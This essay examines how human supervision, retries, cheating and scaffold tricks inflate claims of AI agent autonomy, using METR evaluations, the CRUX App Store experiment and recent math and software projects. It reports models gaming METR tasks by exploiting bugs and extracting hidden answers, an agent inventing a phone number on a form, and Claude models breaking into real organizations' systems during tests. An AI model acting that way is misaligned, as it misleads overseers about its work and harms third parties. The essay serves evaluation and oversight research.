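METR reports its results as a time horizon, the length of task that it expects a model to complete successfully half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. In November 2025, METR calculated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max under several rules.

| Treatment of disputed runs and tasks | Time horizon |
|---|---|
| Cheating counts as failure, all tasks included | 2 h 42 min |
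| The same, without seven faulty tasks | 3 h 28 min |
| Cheating counts as success, all tasks included | About 3 h 48 min |
| Cheating counts as success, without the seven tasks | About 5 h 15 min |

Cheating appeared in only 14 of the 385 runs checked for it. METR found the seven faulty tasks by reading failed runs, which it called "a highly biased procedure", since nobody was looking for tasks that were too easy. Removing the faulty tasks also raised the older GPT-5's time horizon by about 28%, so this bias affects the absolute figures more than the comparison between the two models.

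By June 2026, how cheating was scored mattered far more than any of these adjustments. METR (2026) estimated the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours if it counted cheating runs as failures, 71 hours if it discarded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. It considered none of these figures robust. Cheating meant exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task did not allow. In one task, the model extracted hidden code that revealed the expected answer. An agent that does this has had no live help, but its success is weak evidence that it could do the task.

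### One set of failures, two scores

Correcting an agent's mistakes makes sense in a risk assessment. Under the 2024 protocol, evaluators consider whether another team could "rapidly and predictably improve" the score. If someone who stole a model could fix a bad habit in an afternoon, the habit does not reduce the risk. A risk assessment is therefore meant to find an upper bound on what the model could do. In June 2026, for example, METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to get a quick upper bound. The tasks did not provide one, and METR concluded that it would need more hard tasks.

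A claim that an agent is autonomous describes the agent as it is, including its prompt. If the agent keeps stopping for permission, a customer who buys it has to pay someone to answer, even if a better prompt would have solved the problem.

Suppose that the sales agent attempts ten test tasks and fails five. The outcomes below are invented.

| What went wrong | Kind of failure | Result for a risk assessment | Result for an autonomy claim |
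|---|---|---|---|
| The database server went down | Spurious, caused by infrastructure | Success on rerun | Success on rerun |
| The agent found the right figure, then waited for someone to confirm it | Spurious | Counts as success | Failure |
| The scaffold cut off the end of the question | Spurious | Success after a fix and rerun | Failure |
| The agent rechecked its queries until the budget ran out | Tradeoff | Success after a patch that the evaluators had decided on during validation | Failure |
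| The agent counted refunds as sales | Real | Failure | Failure |

Adding the five runs that succeeded at the first attempt gives nine successes out of ten for the risk assessment and six for the autonomy claim. If the evaluators had not decided in advance to patch the tradeoff, the count for the risk assessment would be eight. A company that advertised the 90% as its agent's unassisted success rate would be counting three runs that a person had to rescue.

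The developer could reasonably repair the scaffold that cut off the question, since the repair doesn't depend on the content of any task. But the repaired agent is a new version, so the developer should run all ten tasks again and report the second set of results in full. Rerunning only the failed task would give the agent a second chance at it while keeping any lucky successes on the others.

### The CRUX app experiment

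*Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis et al., 2026) describes the first experiment from CRUX (Collaborative Research for Updating AI eXpectations), a project that gives agents long tasks in real settings and studies the logs. The researchers asked an agent to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. They were less interested in the programming than in the bureaucracy around it, which includes security certificates, a privacy policy, compliance forms and Apple's review. The agent would succeed if the app was published, but the researchers also counted how often they had to step in.

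The agent was OpenClaw running Claude Opus 4.6. It had its own virtual Mac, which it could control almost completely, and accounts with GitHub, Gmail and Apple's developer program. The setup took about eight hours of human work and $50 in model fees. The researchers then did two dry runs without submitting anything to Apple, and fixed the faults they found in the scaffold. The dry runs used the same task as the final run, so there was no separate test task. This probably did not inflate the result much, since the researchers kept most of OpenClaw's default settings, but the experiment is not evidence of how well the same setup would handle a different task.

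The researchers told the agent that they were evaluating it. They thought a capable model might work this out anyway, and that an agent that publishes an app has shown it can do so whether or not it knows about the test. They also wanted to explain that they would judge the agent on avoidable requests for help, but that it was free to hand over some obstacles, such as the CAPTCHA puzzles websites use to keep out bots. They feared that without this explanation, the agent might avoid asking for help even when it should.

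The agent took about 45 minutes to write a breathing-exercise app, publish a privacy policy, complete the forms and submit everything. Apple approved the app ten days later. Its sound switch does nothing, and a screenshot in the store listing has formatting errors.

During those ten days, the researchers intervened five times, and they judged that four of the interventions were not the agent's fault. OpenClaw crashed once and needed a restart, and Apple's rules required a person to approve the release. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues explain in an essay version of the paper that people also had to log in to the developer account and deal with security prompts that Apple prevents software from clicking.

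Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that treating the crash as an infrastructure problem was a judgment call. METR's guidelines would support that decision, since they class a bug that crashes the agent as spurious. But when the claim is that an agent can work autonomously, the crash should probably count against it. OpenClaw is the agent's own scaffold, and anyone else using OpenClaw would also have to notice the crash and restart it.

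The remaining intervention was avoidable. While waiting for Apple's decision, the agent could not find login details that the researchers had already given it, and asked for help. A team member suggested reusing those details and completing the security check. The agent searched its memory, found an access key stored where it should have been, and resumed checking on the review without logging in. Although it did not follow the suggestion exactly, this counts as live help because the agent was stuck until someone replied.

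The agent also made a mistake that did not lead to an intervention. Apple's form had a field for a phone number, and the agent invented one from a range reserved for fiction instead of asking the researchers. Apple approved the app anyway. The researchers checked on the agent once a day and the submission took 45 minutes, so they found the invented number only later, when they reviewed the logs. They now recommend having a second agent watch the first and flag problems as they happen.

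They suspect that their instructions may have encouraged the agent to invent the number, because they had said they would count avoidable requests for help. This is a drawback of scoring agents by interventions, since an agent risks a worse score by asking for a phone number but not by making one up. It also weakens the case for telling the agent about the evaluation. Publishing the app shows that the agent could do so, whatever it had been told. But how often it asks for help depends partly on its willingness to ask, which hearing about the evaluation may well have changed. The count of one avoidable intervention is therefore less trustworthy than the fact that the app was published.

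The whole run cost about $1,000. Building and submitting the app cost $25, and nearly all the rest went on checking whether Apple had made a decision. The researchers had set the agent to wake every five minutes instead of OpenClaw's usual 30, or almost 2,900 times in ten days. Partway through, without being asked, the agent began handing the checks to smaller helper agents and keeping shorter notes. This cut the cost from $35 an hour to $3. At the original rate, ten days would have cost $8,400.

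The experiment is fairly convincing as a warning about what agents can do, because a spammer would need to do the eight hours of setup only once and could then submit many apps. The researchers told Apple about their results four weeks before publishing them. The experiment is much weaker as a measure of autonomy, because it was a single run and Apple's reviewers raised no objections, so nobody knows how the agent would have dealt with a rejection.

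### Containing an agent that works alone

Evaluators still need to contain an agent that gets no help with its task, and someone has to be able to stop it. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) examines tests in which the instructions told Claude models that they were in a simulation without internet access. A configuration mistake had connected them to the internet, and they broke into the systems of real organizations. The company had disclosed three of these cases in July, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), after finding them in a review of transcripts. Infosecurity Magazine reports that an automated search of 141,000 transcripts had missed a fourth. According to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*, the company blamed both its operational security and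 the models' willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Evaluators should therefore check that the agent cannot reach real systems, rather than rely on what its prompt says about its surroundings. A person or an automatic monitor also has to watch the agent while it works, because a later review of transcripts cannot stop a run.

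## How supervision inflates reported autonomy

In the invented sales example, the company's agent scored 85% with live help and 40% alone before any guidance. This 45-point gap has three parts.

| Scores compared | Difference | What the difference represents |
|---|---|---|
| 85% with live help, 72% on the same tasks without it | 13 points | Live help, which ends when the engineer leaves |
| 72% on the guided tasks, 58% on the test tasks | 14 points | Gains confined to the guided tasks |
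| 58% on the test tasks, 40% before any guidance | 18 points | Gains that carry over to new tasks |

Retained guidance added 32 points on the tasks where the engineer gave it and 18 points on new tasks, so a little over half of its effect carried over. A customer with new questions benefits only from the 18-point gain.

This breakdown assumes that the two sets of tasks are equally hard, because the company never ran the original agent on the test tasks. The company could avoid this assumption by keeping a copy of the original agent and running both versions on the test tasks after freezing the final one. The model version, budget and scoring would also have to stay the same throughout.

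The original agent also needs a reasonable prompt. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) re-examined a claim that a model's score on a writing task rose from 44.0 to 67.0 when it criticised and revised its own drafts. The prompt for the first draft had left out useful instructions that appeared in the feedback prompt. When they moved those instructions into the first prompt, the model scored 81.8 on its first draft, and revising lowered this to 75.1. A careless starting prompt for the sales agent would likewise make the engineer's guidance look more valuable than it was.

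The 13 points do not reflect all of the engineer's live help. The agent changed during the guided phase, so it attempted the early tasks with almost no retained guidance and the late ones with nearly all of it. On the early tasks, live help may have accounted for most of the gap between 40% and 85%. To measure how much live help adds to the finished agent, the engineer would have to help the frozen version with new tasks.

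Chance affects all of these differences. For success rates p₁ and p₂ on two separate sets of n₁ and n₂ tasks, the standard error of the difference is

√(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂).

The standard error of the 14-point difference is √(0.72 × 0.28/100 + 0.58 × 0.42/100), or about 6.7 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1 to 27 points. The company has some evidence that part of the gain was confined to the guided tasks, but can't tell whether that part was trivial or most of the improvement. Halving the standard error would take 400 tasks in each set.

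Comparisons on the same tasks are usually more precise, because neither score can benefit from an easier set. If b of n tasks succeed only with live help and c succeed only without it, the standard error of the difference is √(b + c − (b − c)²/n)/n. With n = 100, b = 15 and c = 2, the difference is 13 points and its standard error is 3.9. Running the original agent on the test tasks would make the 18-point estimate more precise for the same reason.

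### Reporting the assisted score as the agent's own

A company can advertise the 85% without meaning to mislead, since its staff saw that success rate throughout development. A reviewer can check the claim by asking for a record of every human message, edit and approval between the start of each task and the answer. The reviewer can also run the frozen agent on new tasks without human help. Thirty tasks would be enough to raise serious doubts, since an agent with an 85% success rate should solve about 25, while one with a 58% success rate should solve about 17.

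The gap between assisted and unassisted scores can be much larger than in the sales example. Shi, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Can Language Models Solve Olympiad Programming?*, collected 307 problems from the USA Computing Olympiad, a programming contest for school students. GPT-4 solved 8.7% with a plain prompt and 20.2% with the best automatic method, which let it look up similar problems with their solutions and revise its code after seeing the results on sample cases. The researchers then chose 15 problems that neither GPT-4 nor the weaker GPT-3.5 had solved by any method. Thirteen came from bronze (the easiest of the contest's four levels), one from silver and one from gold.

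A human tutor with access to the solutions discussed each problem with the model. The tutor could mention general concepts or data structures, work through a sample case, and say briefly where the code went wrong. The tutor was not allowed to reveal the correct algorithm, point to the exact faulty lines, or explain the problem or the model's misunderstanding of it. The model could write code up to five times but run it only once, and had three attempts at each problem.

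With this help, GPT-4 solved 13 of the 15 problems (86.7%). GPT-3.5 still solved none and kept proposing fixes unrelated to the feedback. Its failure is good evidence that the tutors did not simply dictate solutions, but some hints came close. In one problem, the tutor asked whether GPT-4 could use the order of the cows to calculate the number of steps directly, which nearly reveals the method. In another, GPT-4 succeeded after learning that it should measure each move from the starting position, not the current one. That sounds like the kind of explanation the rules prohibited, although the researchers say they inspected the conversations for violations.

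The 86.7% success rate comes from only 15 problems, nearly all from the easiest level, so it does not describe Olympiad problems in general. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 60% to 98%. There was also no comparison in which GPT-4 got the same number of drafts and attempts but was told only to try again, so some of the 13 successes may have come from the extra tries. A tutor with the solution at hand could also see whether a draft was right before the model used its single run.

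Models have since become much better at these problems without a tutor. On *USACO*, a public leaderboard for the same 307 problems, GPT-5 scores 69.7% when it can look up textbook chapters and other solved problems, up from 12.5% for GPT-4 with similar lookup in 2024. In November 2026, Vals AI's *IOI* (2026) reported that Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on three years of problems from the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), the world championship for school students. The models had no internet access and could not see their scores while they worked. The 2026 problems were released after the models were trained, so the models could not have memorised those answers. An OpenAI system also beat every human finalist at the AtCoder World Tour Finals, a contest for the world's best competitive programmers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder,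 a top competitive programming contest* (2026). It solved all five problems, including two that no human finalist solved.

*HAS-Bench* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a newer benchmark, compares the two conditions across more kinds of work, with 397 tasks in customer service, coding, research and bargaining. Each agent worked alone in one condition and in equal partnership with a simulated user in the other. GPT-4.1 played the users and, by default, also judged the results. The table shows success rates on the 115 coding tasks and 30 research tasks.

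| Agent's model | Coding, alone | Coding, with simulated user | Research, alone | Research, with simulated user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 39.1% | 52.2% | 13.3% | 66.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 36.5% | 44.3% | 6.7% | 40.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 26.1% | 52.2% | 0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 20.0% | 28.7% | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.7% | 1.7% | 0% | 0% |

Working with a user raised the success rate by an average of 8.4 percentage points across all models and all six benchmark domains, but the effect varied widely. Llama, the smallest model, gained nothing, much like GPT-3.5 with its tutor. Claude Sonnet 4 usually submitted its research proposals after barely consulting the user. GPT-4.1 did worse with a user on airline bookings, falling from 16.1% to 9.7%, but that drop, from five tasks to three, could easily be chance.

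More user involvement did not always help either. In another experiment, the simulated user volunteered relevant information at a fixed point instead of mostly responding to the agent. GPT-4.1 solved 27 coding and research tasks that it had failed in equal partnership, but failed 13 that it had solved in equal partnership.

The coding and research results are the most informative because the agent had the full task description from the start. In the customer service tasks, the user often held information the agent needed, so an agent working alone could fail however capable it was. Wu and colleagues therefore left those domains out of the further experiment. Even the rise from 13.3% to 66.7% comes from only 30 tasks, with GPT-4.1 acting as the agent, the user and the judge. The benchmark shows that the benefit of help depends heavily on the model and the task, but it is weaker evidence of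 how much a real person would add. All five models are also well behind the best ones of late 2026.

### Rerunning and discarding failures

Dropping or rerunning failed tasks raises a score, and with enough retries the gain can be large. Kapoor and colleagues cite AlphaCode, an early code-writing system whose accuracy on contest problems rose from near zero to over 15% with 1,000 retries and over 30% with a million. Retrying is legitimate when the agent does it automatically and the developer reports the cost, but it becomes hidden supervision when a person picks out the failures and restarts them.

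Kapoor and colleagues also reran several published coding agents five times each. Many of the published scores were higher than the best of the five new runs, and some published scores for the simpler systems used as comparisons were lower than the worst. We would expect this pattern if researchers reported their own agent's lucky runs and their competitors' unlucky ones. It could also come from bugs or changes in the underlying models, and the reruns cannot distinguish between these explanations.

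To expose this, the developer can have the software record every run, as it starts, in a numbered list that staff cannot edit. A reviewer then compares the list with the reported results and counts any missing run as a failure. If the score falls noticeably, the claim depends on the developer's reasons for excluding those runs. The list should also mark runs in which someone patched a failure, which METR's guidelines sometimes allow.

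### Stopping at the right answer

A supervisor can raise an agent's score without giving it any hints by ending the run when the right answer appears. If each attempt has an independent 40% chance of success, and a person allows up to three attempts but stops the agent at the first correct answer, the success rate is 1 − 0.6³, or 78%. This has the same effect as rerunning failures, but it is harder to spot because the log contains only one run.

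Huang and colleagues found this problem in research on self-correction. Earlier papers had reported that models improved their answers by reviewing them, but the software in those experiments checked each answer against the answer key and stopped the review once the answer was correct. When Huang and colleagues did the same, GPT-3.5's accuracy on a set of multiple-choice commonsense questions rose from 75.8% to 89.7%. Without the key, the model had to decide for itself whether to keep each answer. Its accuracy fell to 38.1% after one round of review and was 41.8% after two, because it replaced many correct answers with wrong ones.

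The model and review method were the same, so the gap of nearly 48 points came from knowing when to stop. A 2024 survey of such research, *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, accordingly separates a model's feedback on its own work from external information such as answer keys and human feedback. A person who stops a newer model at the right moment can still hide its mistakes, even though newer models may judge their own answers much better than GPT-3.5 did.

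The remedy is to make the agent declare its answer final before anyone who knows the correct one sees it. At the 2025 world finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest, OpenAI's system chose which answers to submit, according to a company statement quoted in Willison (2025). Its first answer was correct on 11 of the 12 problems, and it solved the remaining one on its ninth submission. It was told that its earlier submissions were wrong, but human teams get the same information from the contest's judges. An agent answering questions about sales records usually has no such judge. Vals AI once gave agents a tool for checking their scores during the test, and now lists those results separately because they are not comparable with newer ones.

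### Building task knowledge into the scaffold

A developer can also build the help in before the run. Kapoor and colleagues point out that a lookup table could in principle score 100% on many agent benchmarks. Real cases are less blatant. STeP, for example, includes instructions for particular WebArena tasks. Nobody touches the agent during the test, so the log contains no sign of help. A reviewer can search the prompts, memory and code for names and answers from the test, or change details such as web addresses and column names and see whether the score drops. A reviewer can also put a much weaker model in the same scaffold. If it scores almost as well, most of the original score probably comes from the scaffold.

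The most convincing check uses tasks that did not exist when the developer froze the agent. In *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026) used the 2025 IOI problems to choose the training data and settings for an NVIDIA system. They then ran it during the 2026 contest, before the problems were public. It scored 535.4 out of 600, while the best human contestant scored 498.27.

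Nobody could have built the answers to those problems into the scaffold. The researchers had tailored the system to the contest's format, but that seems to have mattered little. In five later runs, a more general version of the method averaged 521.7 points and scored between 495.0 and 545.8, so the live result was well within the usual range. The run was unofficial, and the contest's organisers did not supervise it. Fresh problems alone cannot prove that nobody helped, so readers have to take the team's word for it. The system also used up to 760 graphics processors, so the competitors did not have equal resources.

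### Leaving repairs until after the run

An agent can finish a task without help and still leave work for a person. If the developer repairs the result afterward and reports the task as a success, the repairs will not appear in the log of the run.

METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) gives some idea of how much work can remain. A pull request (PR) is a proposed change to a project's code that a maintainer can merge or reject. METR had four maintainers from three open-source projects review 296 AI-written changes for SWE-bench Verified. Of these changes, 265 had passed the benchmark's automatic tests. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each change. METR concluded that the maintainers would not merge about half of the changes that passed the tests.

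This estimate allows for disagreement among maintainers. METR also gave the maintainers 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged, and they accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each agent's acceptance rate by 0.68, so an agent with 34% of its changes accepted would score 50%. Agents' success rates as judged by maintainers were on average 24.2 percentage points below those from the automatic tests after this adjustment, and 34.9 points below without it. The adjustment assumes that maintainers are as likely to reject good work from an agent as from a person, which is plausible but hard to verify.

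Some changes were rejected only for poor style or for ignoring the project's conventions. Others broke other code or did not fix the original problem. The maintainers lacked the automatic checks they normally use, which made the reviews less realistic. On the other hand, METR told them not to penalise changes without new tests, which favoured the agents.

The newest of the five models was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the results may not apply to current agents. Some evidence suggested that the models were improving more slowly by the maintainers' standards than by the automatic tests, but METR considers this evidence weak. The difference largely disappeared when METR looked only at models that were the best available at release.

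A reviewer can catch hidden repairs by comparing what the agent submitted with what the company finally used. It also helps to give the agent's unedited work to someone who would have to rely on it, as METR did, because a developer who has watched the agent for weeks may no longer notice the defects they routinely fix.

### When an unassisted score is too low

The agents in METR's study had one attempt each and could not respond to a review, whereas human developers usually revise their work after comments. A change that needs one comment about style therefore counts as a failure, although the agent has done most of the work. For this reason, METR does not claim that the agents could not write acceptable changes, and thinks better prompts and elicitation could fix many of the problems.

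This can matter to a company using the sales agent. Suppose an analyst needs 30 minutes to answer a question by hand and 3 minutes to check the agent's answer. Answering 100 questions by hand would take 50 hours. If the agent gets 58 right and the analyst redoes the other 42, the work takes 26 hours. If the analyst first spends 2 minutes commenting on each wrong answer, and this fixes half of them, the total falls to 19 hours, including a second check of all 42. The agent's unassisted score is 58% in both cases, so it doesn't reflect the extra seven hours saved.

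Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that tests with people are expensive and that the results depend on those people's skill. An assisted score is still useful alongside an unassisted one, as long as readers can tell which is which.

Faulty scoring can also hide an agent's successes. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that tests taken from real software projects can be too strict because developers wrote them to check one particular change rather than every valid solution. To check for this problem, METR showed maintainers 31 changes, covering 27 issues, that had failed the automatic tests. The maintainers found valid changes for only one issue, so overly strict tests probably had little effect on METR's study.

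Poor elicitation can cause a much larger error. One of Ficek and colleagues' models averaged 304 out of 600 on the 2025 IOI problems when it gave a single answer per problem. They also ran it for five rounds. In each round, the model wrote up to 200 programs per problem, and the software submitted ten of them and used their scores to guide the next round. The average rose to 502, well above the 438.3 needed for a gold medal. No person helped with the solutions in either case. An evaluator who tried only single answers would have badly underestimated the model, though the higher score is relevant only where something can grade its attempts.

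Sometimes the obstacle is a technical limit. Vals AI found that Claude Sonnet 5 used up its entire output allowance on 13 of 18 problems before writing any code. An unwritten solution scores zero, so stopping there would have measured the allowance more than the model's programming ability. The test software instead lets any model that runs out continue. This is elicitation rather than live help, because the rule is automatic and nobody looks at the model's work before it applies.

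## Autonomy claims about single large projects

Proving a famous conjecture, discovering an enzyme and writing a compiler are each a single task. The team usually guides the agent on the same problem it later announces as solved, so there is no separate test set and no unassisted score to compare with the assisted one. Repeating the task afterwards doesn't help much, because the solution is public by then.

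One success is also weak evidence of an agent's success rate. If an agent solves a problem on its only attempt, its chance of success could still have been as low as 5%, because an agent with that chance succeeds one time in twenty. Even this estimate assumes the team tried only one problem. A team that tries 500 problems, each with an independent 1% chance of being solved, has a 99.3% chance of solving at least one that it can then announce.

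The result shows that the agent, the people and their tools could do the job together, but outsiders need a record of who did what to judge the agent's share. Kapoor and colleagues count projects like these as evaluations only if the team systematically and publicly documents which parts the agent did and which the human experts did.

### What to record

| Part of the work | What to record | How human help can go unnoticed |
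|---|---|---|
| Choosing the problem | Every problem the team tried, and who chose it | The team announces a success and leaves out the failures |
| Supplying the approach | Every message a person sent, with its date | A short remark contains the main idea |
| Building tests and tools | Who wrote them, and whether they existed before the project | The agent checks its work against tests that took other people years to write |
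| Selecting the output | All finished attempts, and who picked the published one | A specialist discards the wrong answers |
| Verifying the result | Who checked it, and what they corrected | A reviewer repairs a gap and the agent gets the credit |

A reviewer can read everything that people wrote during a long project, because it is usually a tiny fraction of the transcript. Kapoor and colleagues warn that the whole transcript can run to hundreds of millions of tokens, too many for anyone to read in full. The CRUX team released the logs of its iPhone app experiment, so reviewers can check what people wrote there.

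Guo (2026), in *Evaluating mathematical merit*, proposes that mathematicians disclose which functions AI tools performed, such as searching the literature, looking for counterexamples or repairing a proof. This is more useful than a general statement that a paper used AI. Guo would also give people no credit for any step that a standard AI tool can reproduce, even if a person did it by hand. That rule may be fair for judging a mathematician, but it would distort a claim about autonomy, because the agent did not take the steps that a person supplied, even if it could have.

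The names on a paper are also weak evidence of how much an AI did without human help. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, OpenAI signs its recent mathematical results "OpenAI", Anthropic lists Claude as the author, and Google DeepMind's researchers still sign their own names. These are company policies, so a paper signed by Claude may have involved more human help than one signed by dozens of people.

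### The Riemann hypothesis

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and implies tight limits on how far the number of primes up to a given size can stray from its predicted value. The proof is written in Lean, which lets a computer check every step. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that all 175,187 files compiled and that a second, independently written checker found no errors. The proof is therefore correct, but the code doesn't show which ideas came from Alpöge and which from Claude.

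The main evidence about that is a statement by Alpöge. It describes the proof as a descendant of an argument by Stepanov, who dealt with a version of the hypothesis for function fields, an easier setting that mathematicians conquered long ago. Stepanov's method bounds the number of certain points, N, by constructing a function that is zero at all of them. Suppose that the function has a zero of multiplicity m at each point, meaning that its first m − 1 derivatives are zero there too. Suppose also that it can have at most d zeros in total, counted with multiplicity. Then

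mN ≤ d, so N ≤ d/m.

A higher multiplicity gives a better bound, as long as d does not grow just as fast. Whole numbers have no obvious derivative, so it is unclear what multiplicity would mean for them.

Alpöge planned to combine two ideas from a simpler "toy" setting, and he guided the work to a comparable situation for whole numbers. He had been searching for a particular determinant, and with it he and Claude obtained a multiplicity of 2. They could then get more by chaining operations called theta lifts, each of which mimics some additional multiplicity. For a sum over prime powers up to X, Claude suggested a chain of √X lifts, or a thousand when X is a million. Alpöge says that Claude made tens of contributions as surprising as this, and that it "far outpaced" him near the end. By then he was, in his words, "out of my element", because he had little mastery of the mathematics.

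This account of the division of work is fairly detailed and credits both sides with essential contributions. But Alpöge works for the company that sells Claude, and parts of his account rely on Claude itself. Claude compiled the timeline afterward, and Alpöge warns that he is paraphrasing its summaries where he lacks expertise. Experts consulted by Quanta Magazine could not make sense of the outline in his statement, so other mathematicians could not easily check the account against the argument. The dated messages between Alpöge and Claude would be better evidence than anyone's recollection.

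The first entry in the timeline, which runs from October 6 to November 16, is the "Stepanov determinant". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, identifies it as a result that OpenAI had announced, so another company's model supplied some of the starting material.

Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, argues that current AI could not have found the proof alone. Marcus cites Alpöge's extensive guidance and Lean's mathematical library, mathlib, which has more than two million lines and took hundreds or even thousands of people years to build. The guidance was clearly extensive, but one assisted success does not show whether the AI would have failed without it.

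Anthropic describes a partly comparable attempt from August 2026, in which a person asked Claude to work on the Riemann hypothesis and then mostly sent it encouragement, such as "keep going". Claude did not prove the hypothesis, but it found a new related result. It had helper agents look for counterexamples and prove the result again from scratch, and it searched 54 papers to check whether the result was already known. Two Anthropic mathematicians, including Alpöge, then examined the work.

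So Claude failed with almost no mathematical guidance in August and succeeded with a lot of it in November. This suggests that Alpöge's guidance mattered, but it is not a controlled comparison. OpenAI had published its result in the meantime, and the two attempts may also have differed in the version of Claude and the amount of computing.

Even the encouragement in August was live help, though it took very little effort to give. Anthropic thinks it helped Claude get past its initial doubts about whether it could make progress. A developer could have the scaffold send "keep going" whenever the agent stops, so a later run would not need a person for this.

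### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an internal model. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model*, the results fell into 372 groups, and OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. If each group corresponds to one problem, the model made publishable progress on roughly 9% of the problems.

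This release is more informative than most announcements of its kind because it reports the number of problems tried. OpenAI had announced ten other results in August, each on a problem where the main question had seen no progress for at least a decade. Willison (2026), in *1st August 2026*, noted that the company put the cost of each solution at less than $2,000 but did not say how many problems it had spent that much on without solving. OpenAI's Noam Brown acknowledged failures, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances*, but the company did not disclose how many there were or how much human guidance the model had received. In a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, OpenAI explained that people had also worked with the model to turn its arguments into manuscripts.

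The October release resembles an unassisted test in some ways. Open problems have no published solutions to memorize, and a single prompt leaves little room for live help. But the prompt might suggest a method rather than only state the problem. Even "prove that this is true" is a hint if mathematicians did not know whether it was true. The 9% also depends on how OpenAI chose the 4,000 problems, and on whether its staff had refined the prompt on some of them.

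If a mathematician repairs a proof in one of the manuscripts after its release, the repaired version is partly human work. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* describes a public repository with Lean proofs and rules for revising the papers, which should make it easier to separate the model's original output from later corrections.

### The Cohen–Lenstra result

In December 2026, Google DeepMind posted a proof of one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture. The conjecture makes predictions about class groups, which measure how badly unique factorization into primes fails in number systems larger than the whole numbers. AI agents did the work with guidance from the mathematician Carlo Pagano, and a computer checked the main theorems.

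"Guidance" could mean that Pagano picked a promising case and let the agents work on it alone, or that Pagano supplied the central idea, as Alpöge did for the toy setting. These would be very different levels of autonomy, and the computer check doesn't show which one occurred. The three mathematical cases also show that a harder result is not necessarily a more autonomous one. The Riemann hypothesis was by far the most famous of these problems, but OpenAI's manuscripts are better evidence of what a model can do after one prompt.

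### An enzyme discovery

In September 2026, Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system. It resembles CRISPR, a bacterial defense system that biologists use to edit genes. As of early October, nobody knew what the new system did.

The number of agents and the length of the search do not show how much people guided it. To judge that, a reviewer would want to know whether the instructions told the agents to look for anything interesting in the databases or named specific features, whether anyone narrowed the search after seeing early results, and whether the agents or the staff picked this system out of everything the search returned.

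People can steer a search without knowing much about what it will find. Willison reports that when Anthropic used Claude to look for weaknesses in cryptography, its prompts included the reminder "again we are not looking for low hanging fruit". The word "again" suggests that someone had already rejected easier findings. The reminder contains no cryptography, but it changes what the agent looks for next by ruling out easy findings.

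### A compiler and a web framework

In February 2026, Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic had Claude build a C compiler, which translates C code into instructions a processor can run. The project cost about $20,000 in model fees. Kapoor and colleagues report that the compiler could compile the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, and passed a large fraction of the standard test suites. Claude was good at writing code systematically and improving it in response to tests, but struggled with complex optimizations and subtle departures from the language's specification.

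Claude wrote the compiler but did not have to work out what a compiler should do. People had already defined the C language, written the test suites, and produced the Linux code used as a demanding test. People also designed the agent's working environment, which Nguyen later adapted.

People disagreed about how impressive the compiler was. Kapoor and colleagues think this was partly because the project had not made clear what it was measuring. The compiler was very impressive as a demonstration that agents can work productively on a well-defined task for a long time, but less so as software for other people to use. Users complained that it failed to compile even a "hello world" program without further setup.

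Later that month, an engineer at the internet company Cloudflare used Claude to produce vinext, a new version of Next.js, a popular framework for building websites. Cloudflare announced that vinext covered 94% of Next.js and cost $1,100 in model fees. Kapoor and colleagues note that analysts later found persistent security problems. The analysts also doubted that the approach would carry over to other kinds of software, because vinext relied heavily on tests and infrastructure that people had built for Next.js and for Vite, the existing tool that vinext runs on.

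An existing program is a great help to an agent because it shows exactly what the new program should do, and any difference between the two is probably a mistake. The $1,100 does not include the years of human work behind Next.js and Vite, so it is a poor guide to the cost of software that has no predecessor. The security problems show the limits of this help, since code can pass every feature test and still be easy to attack.

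Reliance on existing tests doesn't make these projects less autonomous in every sense. Another team could use the same public tests without asking anyone for help, just as mathematicians use published theorems. But a test that an engineer writes after watching the agent fail contains guidance about that failure. A project record should therefore list existing tests separately from those written in response to the agent's failures. For vinext, an accurate claim would be that an agent and an engineer cheaply reimplemented a well-tested framework.

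### The same task with and without guidance

Most large projects are run only once, either with a guide or without one. An experiment by Dimitris Papailiopoulos and collaborators in March 2026 was run both ways. Kapoor and colleagues, who include Papailiopoulos, describe the task as training a transformer, the type of neural network behind LLMs, to work as a general-purpose computer. The network would have to learn to carry out computations in general instead of memorizing the results of particular ones.

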